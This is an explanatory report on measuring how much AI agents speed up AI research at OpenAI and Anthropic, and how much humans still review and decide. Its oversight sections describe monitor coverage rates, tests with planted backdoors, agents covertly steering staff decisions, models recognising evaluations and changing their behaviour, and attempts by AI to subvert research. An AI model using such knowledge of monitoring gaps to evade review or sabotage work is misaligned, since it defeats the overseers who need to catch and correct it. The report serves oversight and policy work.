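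OpenAI published its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. By October, agents were running for almost 46 hours, or 5.7 workdays, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An hour spent on a dead end adds as much to this figure as an hour spent on a breakthrough. The median researcher's daily use had risen from more than $600 in August to $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the heaviest use reached $23,000 a day.

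Use of AI can grow far faster than research does. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reported that the median output of its coding agent, Codex, in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. It rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. These increases measure how much Codex produced, and don't show that the departments' work sped up by the same factors.

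Task success is more informative. OpenAI estimated that agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the increase may come from choosing more suitable ones. Success varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

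In interviews for the second report, OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is better evidence that AI contributed to progress than any count of hours, although it relies on the researchers' recollections.

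OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough estimate based on a hypothetical question, but it is far below what one might infer from 5.7 agent workdays.

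### What a fourfold uplift would mean

Ryan Greenblatt objected to Anthropic's fourfold figure soon after the company announced Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity, and distinguished four possible meanings:

- Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it.
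- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the workforce would have to be, with similar skills and no AI.
- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The fraction of work done by AI can mean, for example, its share of the lines of code.

These meanings can give very different numbers for the same company. Making everyone four times faster is worth much more than having four times as many people, who would have to divide the work and keep one another informed. A reader commented on Redwood Research's blog that the last two meanings are nearly useless because AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic's later description of its March poll partly answers this objection, since it limited the question to projects that staff would have pursued regardless. The poll still does not establish that AI was as useful as having everyone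 work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial figure was about 1.55. Greenblatt's median forecast was that AI would automate coding in four years. Convincing evidence that the serial figure was really 4 would have shortened that forecast to about 1.3 years.

To turn faster labour into faster progress, Greenblatt uses a simple formula:

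research speed = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in compute for experiments)^0.45

If labour becomes four times faster and compute stays the same, algorithmic research goes about 2.15 times faster. But Greenblatt attributes only two thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster labour doesn't increase in size. Overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of about 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. Greenblatt and Anthropic both think a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace of progress.

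Estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling differ sharply. Anthropic estimated about 40, roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Greenblatt's formula requires only 5.3, and a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8. For Anthropic's number to fit the formula, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55. Greenblatt considers values as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible, so Anthropic could be nearly right if compute matters much more than Greenblatt thinks. Alternatively, the staff's answers may have expressed a general impression that does not correspond to any exact kind of uplift.

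Greenblatt also rejected Anthropic's reassurance that any acceleration that led to Mythos must have come from its weaker predecessors. Greenblatt replied that if those models had already sped up research, a stronger model should speed it up even more.

METR's Thomas Kwa estimated a higher uplift than Greenblatt, based on the amount of code researchers produce. If coding is half the work and AI speeds up nothing else, Amdahl's law implies that code per day can at most double. An eightfold rise therefore implies that researchers changed how they work, provided the extra lines are comparable to the old ones. To account for this, Kwa used a model in which people can partly replace other work with code. If coding and other work matter equally in this model, a researcher's output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives 2.83 times the output, which Kwa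 lowered to roughly 2.5 to allow for possible flaws in the data.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Agents also make it easy to produce code of little value. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines to do the same thing, and that about half the code might have very little value. If so, eight times as many lines would contain only about 2.7 times as much useful code, and Kwa's model would give an uplift of 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess.

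Greenblatt's formula makes it possible to compare the rival figures, assuming that compute for experiments stays the same:

| Labour speedup | Source of the figure | Speed of algorithmic research | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.83 | Kwa's model, before allowances | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3 | Needed for a doubling, by Greenblatt's formula | 2.5x | 2.0x |
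| 40 | Needed for a doubling, by Anthropic's estimate | 7.6x | 5.4x |

The bottom row goes beyond the thirtyfold range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula. The other rows are also uncertain, because Greenblatt considers exponents on labour between 0.3 and 0.7 possible, and with those exponents a fourfold labour speedup would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. The overall speedup would therefore be uncertain even if uplift were known exactly. In November, METR avoided this conversion by estimating the pace of Anthropic's progress from its models' scores, but it then had to work out how much of the change in pace AI had caused.

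Better data could still narrow the dispute about uplift. Greenblatt wants companies to publish the exact survey questions and how long staff spent on them, and would prefer an outside group to interview employees who understand the different meanings of uplift. A company could also test how wordy its agents are by having an AI system delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code. If the system deleted a much larger share of the AI code, the eightfold figure would shrink accordingly.

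## Measuring what humans still decide and check

Even an exact figure for the research speedup would not show who controls the research. Two companies could each develop models twice as fast as before. At one, senior researchers might study the evidence before approving a large training run. At the other, agents might choose the runs while a manager approves every request without reading it. METR's method of estimating Anthropic's pace from its models' scores could give both companies the same result.

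Dropping human checks can make research faster. Human review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic finding, that Claude's sessions are waiting for human input around 80% of the time. A company that stopped reviewing would therefore look more productive, at least until the mistakes it had missed began to slow its work.

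Some plans for slowing AI development already treat pace and control separately. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would cross a limit only after reaching a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The plan needs measures of both capability and control, and companies have published much less about control.

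### Execution, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues propose a set of such measures, which they want CAISSI, the US federal centre for AI standards and evaluation, to develop into a reporting standard. The handoff from people to agents covers three functions:

- Execution is the work itself, such as writing research code, filtering training data and supplying the rewards in reinforcement learning.
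- Review includes monitoring agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their goals, plans and results.
- Decision-making means choosing what to study and authorising steps that would be harmful or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as releasing a model.

Execution is the most automated part of AI research and development. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. AI systems also do most of the review. People still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions.

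The proposed measures focus on human review and decision-making because counts of AI work are becoming less informative. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Any company that works this way will have a tiny ratio of human to AI output, whether or not people are still in charge.

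### Grading tasks from AL0 to AL5

To measure how much of its research is led by AI agents, a company needs a list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) offers a first version, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations that economists use to study automation. Its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task of a computer research scientist is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

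Epoch AI's tasks are much narrower. For example, one category has separate tasks for watching training runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and serving finished models reliably. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It took particular care with tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about them.

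Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same scale, with these levels:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work much as before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
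| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. A list based on human work could also become outdated. Agents might not need to write each other memos, for example, and future systems might improve AI in ways that look nothing like current research.

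Anthropic published its own figures on automation in September 2026, alongside measurements of agent oversight and compute allocation. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation levels.

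By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous. More than 90% was at "AI collaborates" (AL3) or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where AI does large pieces of the work but people still make the decisions.

A few wrong grades would not explain such a large rise in AI-led work. But Claude did both the investigation and the grading, so a consistent bias could still make the measured amount of AI-led work too high or too low. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely someone directed the work, which written records may not show.

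*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of these figures, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The last step, from AL4 to AL5, is the hardest to extrapolate because it requires the company's managers to choose to stop supervising the work, which better models may tempt them to do.

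### What an average can hide

Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks in each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those 26 could be spread out, with two or three in every line, or they could include all ten tasks in one line, such as the search for better training data. The company would report 26% in both cases, but in the second, agents would propose, run and judge the experiments in that line while people only supervised.

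If the supervisors of that line stop checking, its ten tasks move from AL4 to AL5. With the company's other 74 tasks at AL3, its average automation level rises only from 3.26 to 3.36, although that line of research is now wholly automated.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in the parts of its research it measured, which is evidence that no line of research there was fully automated in August 2026. Its overall figure of 26% does not show whether AI led every task in some line of research.

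### What agents may do without approval

The danger from an autonomous agent depends partly on what it can use. An agent that only makes code run faster on AI chips can do less harm than one that helps train and test a successor. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute agents can spend on experiments without human approval, and whether agents have access to training runs and to the tests used to evaluate models.

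They would apply this measure to groups of agents as well as to individual agents, because a limit on each agent gives little indication of how large an experiment a group could run. If 1,000 agents may each use 10 hours of processor time without approval, together they could run a 10,000-hour experiment that no person had authorised.

Chan and colleagues propose a broader record (metric 14) of what AI systems are allowed to do and how much human review each action needs. It would cover changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data. Companies should find it fairly easy to compile because they already have to set access controls for their agents. But it would record only the official rules, so it wouldn't show whether staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without much thought.

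Some decisions may be too important to delegate however capable agents become. Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to name them, and suggest several candidates:

- approving a costly training run
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
- pausing development on safety grounds
- retiring or replacing a model

In November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering mandatory human review and approval for certain decisions, but had not specified which. Epoch AI's taxonomy includes research decisions, such as which experiment to run next, but not safety decisions, such as whether to relax monitoring. A voluntary list of decisions that require human review and approval would at least let outsiders compare companies.

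### Whether people exercise their own judgement

A rule that people must approve a decision has little value if they accept whatever the agents recommend. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some might have chosen it anyway, so this figure alone does not show how much the agents influenced them, but it gives companies good reason to test their own staff.

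A company could test human review by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with the agents' real ones and measuring how many of the flawed ones people reject. It should also record how often the same people reject sound proposals, because someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Chan and colleagues propose a survey on real decisions (metric 7), which staff could complete whenever they sign off a large training run or another major step. It would ask whether AI had produced the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the decision memo. It would also ask whether staff had adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes, and what oversight they had exercised. The answers could show AI's influence growing while the formal rules stayed the same. Researchers might understate that influence to protect their reputations, so the survey works best alongside the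 planted proposals.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to describe any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. The number of such cases could be misleading by itself, because a company that looked harder would probably find more.

### Whether review catches mistakes

People review very little of what agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. People review about 50 of those, or one in every one to two million. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions reached human reviewers.

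These tiny shares do not necessarily mean that oversight is weak. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, according to IT之家. An automated system checked actions before agents carried them out and blocked about one in 47,000. No human team could have checked a billion decisions. Chan and colleagues add that more capable agents might make fewer errors. Oversight could then improve even if humans reviewed a smaller share of the work.

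This is a good argument against using the human share as a measure of safety, but it assumes that the automated monitors work. Human reviewers are the last defence when monitors fail, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. Coverage is also incomplete, since OpenAI reports monitoring its frontier models in "most" deployment settings.

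A company can test its monitors and human reviewers together by planting known flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many escape both. Regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients.

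Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 90 and people notice four of the other ten, so the miss rate is 6%. But a flag is only useful if it leads to a correction. If the company corrects only 45 of the 90 flagged flaws, plus the four that people noticed, 51 of the original 100 remain. Companies should therefore also report how many flaws they fix. At Anthropic, only about one in 2,000 flags reaches a person.

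Apollo Research has tested automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures of varying severity in records of real agent work. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who receive the automated reviewers' reports. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review or of the AI summaries that precede it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

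Chan and colleagues propose a related experiment as their metric 3. A company would instruct an AI system to subvert research in a closed copy of its working environment and report the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight detected, overall and by type of task. The closed environment prevents real damage but makes the test less realistic. Tests with planted flaws have a similar weakness, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work.

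### How long a warning waits

Agents can keep working after a monitor has flagged them, so companies also need to measure their own response time. Pistillo and colleagues add up three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows why the last delay matters. A monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The first two delays made up only about a tenth of the total time, so measuring them alone would have made the response look excellent. Anthropic says that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days early in a model's deployment, but these figures do not measure how soon it fixes the problems.

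A serious incident could also produce more flags than people can handle. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident with 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 cases a week:

5,000 flags ÷ 50 reviews a week = 100 weeks

The last case would wait almost two years. To clear the backlog in a week, the company would have to review cases a hundred times as fast, and it would also have to deal with new ones.

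The example assumes that a person has to look at every flag. Anthropic's monitors produce 100,000 flags in an ordinary week, and automated filtering reduces them to about 50 that people review. If the extra 5,000 were typical, they would add only two or three cases, and reviewers may be able to handle far more than 50 a week in an emergency. The backlog would become dangerous if most of the flags were serious, or if nobody could trust the filter. Even so, a sudden rise in waiting times would be a useful warning that reviewers were struggling, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments could use it to decide when to intervene.

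A company could shorten the delays by letting AI systems resolve flags themselves. That might be sensible, since they can stop a harmful task much sooner than a person can, but it would remove people from the process the measure is supposed to track. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore report agent-resolved flags separately, with their own response times.

### How much oversight the work needs

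The same amount of review may be enough for one group of agents and far too little for another. Three of Chan and colleagues' metrics help estimate how much oversight the research needs.

Misalignment evaluations (metric 4) test whether models tend to deceive people, sabotage work or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Many companies already run these evaluations, but they may underestimate misalignment because frontier models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour.

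Metric 10 counts attempts by AI systems to subvert real research, including failed ones. A company would record what the system tried to do, how staff found out and how much damage it caused or could have caused. The company would also judge whether the system had pursued a goal or misunderstood its instructions. A rising count could mean that agents need more oversight or that detection has improved. A low count is also ambiguous, because systems may hide what they do.

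Metric 9 would track ordinary mistakes. A company would examine random samples of AI-generated code, data analyses and training-run logs. For each defect, it would record the severity, what kind of review the work had received, and whether staff found the defect before or after the work went into use. If defects became more common while the amount of review stayed the same, the agents would probably need more oversight.

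Chan and colleagues also rate how easily companies could collect each metric and how sensitive the results would be:

| Metric | Main result | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Tests of oversight | Share of staged subversion detected | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendency to misbehave in tests | High | Low to moderate |
| 7. AI in major decisions | AI's role in each decision | Low to moderate | High |
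| 9. Defects in AI work | Defect rate by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions allowed with and without review | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

They recommend that companies start tracking oversight with permission lists, the survey on major decisions and records of how researchers spend their time. They expect the defect records to take the most effort, partly because people and AI systems often write different parts of the same code, and partly because researchers can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. The defect records are worth the effort because, of the six metrics, only they directly track the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

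## Independent assessment inside a developer

A company that collects all of these measurements can still choose which ones to publish. Outside assessors could correct for that if the company gives them access and lets them report what they find. The fullest attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI.

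### The terms of access

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. It lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees. It also received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

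METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), so it could not rerun the tests behind the scores. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data, although METR received more data than it had expected.

METR took no payment and is funded by donations. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

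METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text, but METR could state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted information.

### From benchmark scores to a doubling

The calculation starts with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose during a baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025, with how fast they rose over the following year. Some models in the second period were never released publicly, so METR dated them by the day most employees could use them.

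Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the second period as in the first. METR's graph shows the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15.

Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Later, unreleased internal models continued on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more plausible. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

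METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The most important choice is how to assume the difficulty of test questions is distributed. The further the hardest questions are assumed to lie above the rest, the more points a model gains by solving a few more of them. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest models' scores depend on a small number of hard questions. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

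The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR also suggests that the company's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the baseline too low. If its normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the same recent scores would give a ratio of only 1.6.

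Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period on tasks with clear goals and gradable results. Progress on open-ended work may have been slower. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The judgement relied partly on internal evidence that readers cannot see.

The published points can be interpreted in other ways. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump at Mythos and a smaller change of slope, to 1.63 times the earlier pace, or 1.69 times after allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect later research. dprkay still thought METR was probably right that the pace had now doubled, but suspected that it had been closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026. METR's data count against a jump alone but fit a jump combined with a moderate acceleration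 quite well.

### How much of the change came from AI

METR first had to consider whether compute explained the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was already growing during the baseline period, so compute could explain the steeper trend only if its growth had sped up. METR had the company's records of training compute and was confident that faster growth had not caused the acceleration. As dprkay notes, this may not rule out a single unusually large training run, which could improve one model without changing the long-term growth of compute.

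The remaining possible explanations were AI, hiring, better ideas and other changes inside the company. METR could not observe how Anthropic would have done without AI, so it had to use internal data and interviews to judge how much each factor contributed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

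Staff also voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls. Their average estimate for October was that the company's best internal model sped up their work roughly twelvefold. METR considered this very loose evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold labour speedup with unchanged compute would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, near the top of the range METR considered possible.

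METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors played a large role in late 2025. If progress had exactly doubled, then on the simplest reading AI would have added 0.8 of the old pace and everything else 0.2, so Anthropic without AI would still have been moving 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% is a subjective estimate that METR called substantially uncertain. The finding that progress sped up is much more secure, because it is at least supported by a published series of scores.

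AI helped mainly as a tool that people used. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### What the redactions cost

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore debate the capability index, as dprkay did, but they cannot examine the evidence that influenced METR most.

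The loss is greatest for the claims about causes and the future. A reader who doubts that AI explains 80% of the acceleration cannot examine the competing explanations, because Anthropic redacted at least one of them. The published text describes one researcher's preferred interpretation only as an unnamed factor other than AI. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check that finding either. METR acknowledged that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

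Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety. When a company redacts evidence from a report, someone outside has at least seen it. Here nobody outside completed the analysis, so Anthropic's statements about its compute allocation still have no independent verification.

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of which methods made research faster would help competitors copy them, and a report meant to warn about acceleration could add to it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched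 his own. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The right to redact sometimes does less damage than this. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, apart from the omissions disclosed in the report, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about the speed of research is harder to publish because much of it also reveals how to do the research.

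Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the unredacted report. Brinsa was more critical and thought the delay mattered as much as the secrecy. If a model helps to build its successor, outsiders would need to act in the months between an internal advance and its disclosure.

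Six weeks before METR's report, Ajeya Cotra set out a stricter standard in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that outsiders should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on hard scientific questions, and that they should see enough of the evidence to form their own view. Published evidence also lets companies learn from one another's safety practices and exposes evaluators who are careless or too friendly. Cotra conceded that some redactions would be unavoidable. By this standard, METR's assessment is a credible expert opinion that other experts cannot properly test.

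### Evaluators who stay

An assessor who visits for eleven weeks can measure the pace of research only once, and that pace may change within months. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its staff and non-public data, and can follow the research as it happens. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of these evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

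Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for placing independent evaluators inside a developer. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its public release, when the company might already have been using it internally for months. Testing the finished model also reveals little about the company's monitors and procedures. The argument is even stronger for research acceleration, which is a property of the whole company and would not show up in tests of a single model.

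Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The November assessment shows how much can be left out under terms like these, even if the developer has no veto.

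Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for evaluators. They need expertise in testing frontier models, and should not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that their access fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI decides what each assessor needs and gives access to its models, code, data and staff discussions on that basis. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement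 Mowshowitz compared to contract work.

Apollo has published its terms in more detail. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and write two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

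This last condition would have made METR's work at Anthropic harder, because interviews were an important source on what had caused the acceleration. A researcher's opinion that hiring mattered most is hard to verify independently, and a company might not want to confirm it. The first assessments at OpenAI focus on alignment and safeguards in any case, so no outside group has yet checked the company's figures on research acceleration as METR did at Anthropic.

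### Who chooses, who pays and who may redact

All of this access is voluntary. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected in September that METR had too few staff and close social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

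The objection about authority is the most serious of these. METR probably doesn't need the companies' money, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it does need their permission. METR acknowledged in its assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised the redactions anyway, but a less confident evaluator might have kept quiet, and readers would have had no way to tell.

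The White House Accord on Super Intelligence publicly commits its signatories to outside assessment. Anthropic, one of the signatories, describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording does not specify who picks the evaluator or how much the evaluator sees. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise of access like an employee's. Mowshowitz found the claim about the Accord plausible, which suggests that a company can keep this commitment while offering considerably less than Altman had promised.

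California's SB 813 relies instead on independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI developers. Under an early version of the bill, from 2025, the attorney general would have approved these bodies, and developers they certified would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm. State approval can keep out assessors who lack expertise or independence, but it does less to prevent leniency if developers can choose among the approved bodies, because an assessor known for strictness could lose clients. Assessors certifying safe practice would also be addressing a different question from METR's, since a company could follow every safety procedure while its research accelerated.

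The state's Executive Order N-9-26 is a weaker instrument than a statute. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but permanently requiring private companies to admit assessors would normally take legislation.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is useful mainly for its differences:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays or supplies resources | Who limits publication |
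|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of acceleration | Anthropic invited METR | METR's donors; Anthropic gave tokens | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR's embedded team | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives equipment and desks | Anthropic can redact some sensitive findings |
| Apollo's pilot | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm staff statements that Apollo cannot establish independently |
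| Supervision of US national banks | The government | Banks, through compulsory fees | The law keeps examination reports confidential |

National banks pay for their own supervision, but this gives them little influence because they cannot hire a more lenient examiner or dismiss one. AI developers could fund assessments through a similar levy, which would also make it possible to examine a company that never invites assessors in.

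Bank supervision does not solve the problem of redactions, because the public does not see examiners' reports either. It works without publication because the examiners belong to an agency that can read everything and order a bank to change. METR has no such power, so its findings have an effect only if they persuade people outside the company. A government assessor with full access could act on evidence that would be dangerous to publish, but outside scientists still could not check its reasoning. Congress could subpoena the evidence from October 2026, but someone would have to repeat the measurement to find out whether the pace had changed since.

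## Proposals for disclosure and reporting

A standing duty to report would require companies to provide new figures every few months, without anyone having to negotiate another visit. Advocates disagree about who should receive the figures. Some want them made public, because people cannot debate research they know nothing about. Others want companies to file them confidentially with a government agency, which could ask for details that companies would not show their rivals.

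Every proposal has to specify what companies report, to whom and how often, which companies must report, and what happens if a report is false or never arrives. Most proposals cover the contents of the report in far more detail than the consequences of a false or missing one.

### Telling the public

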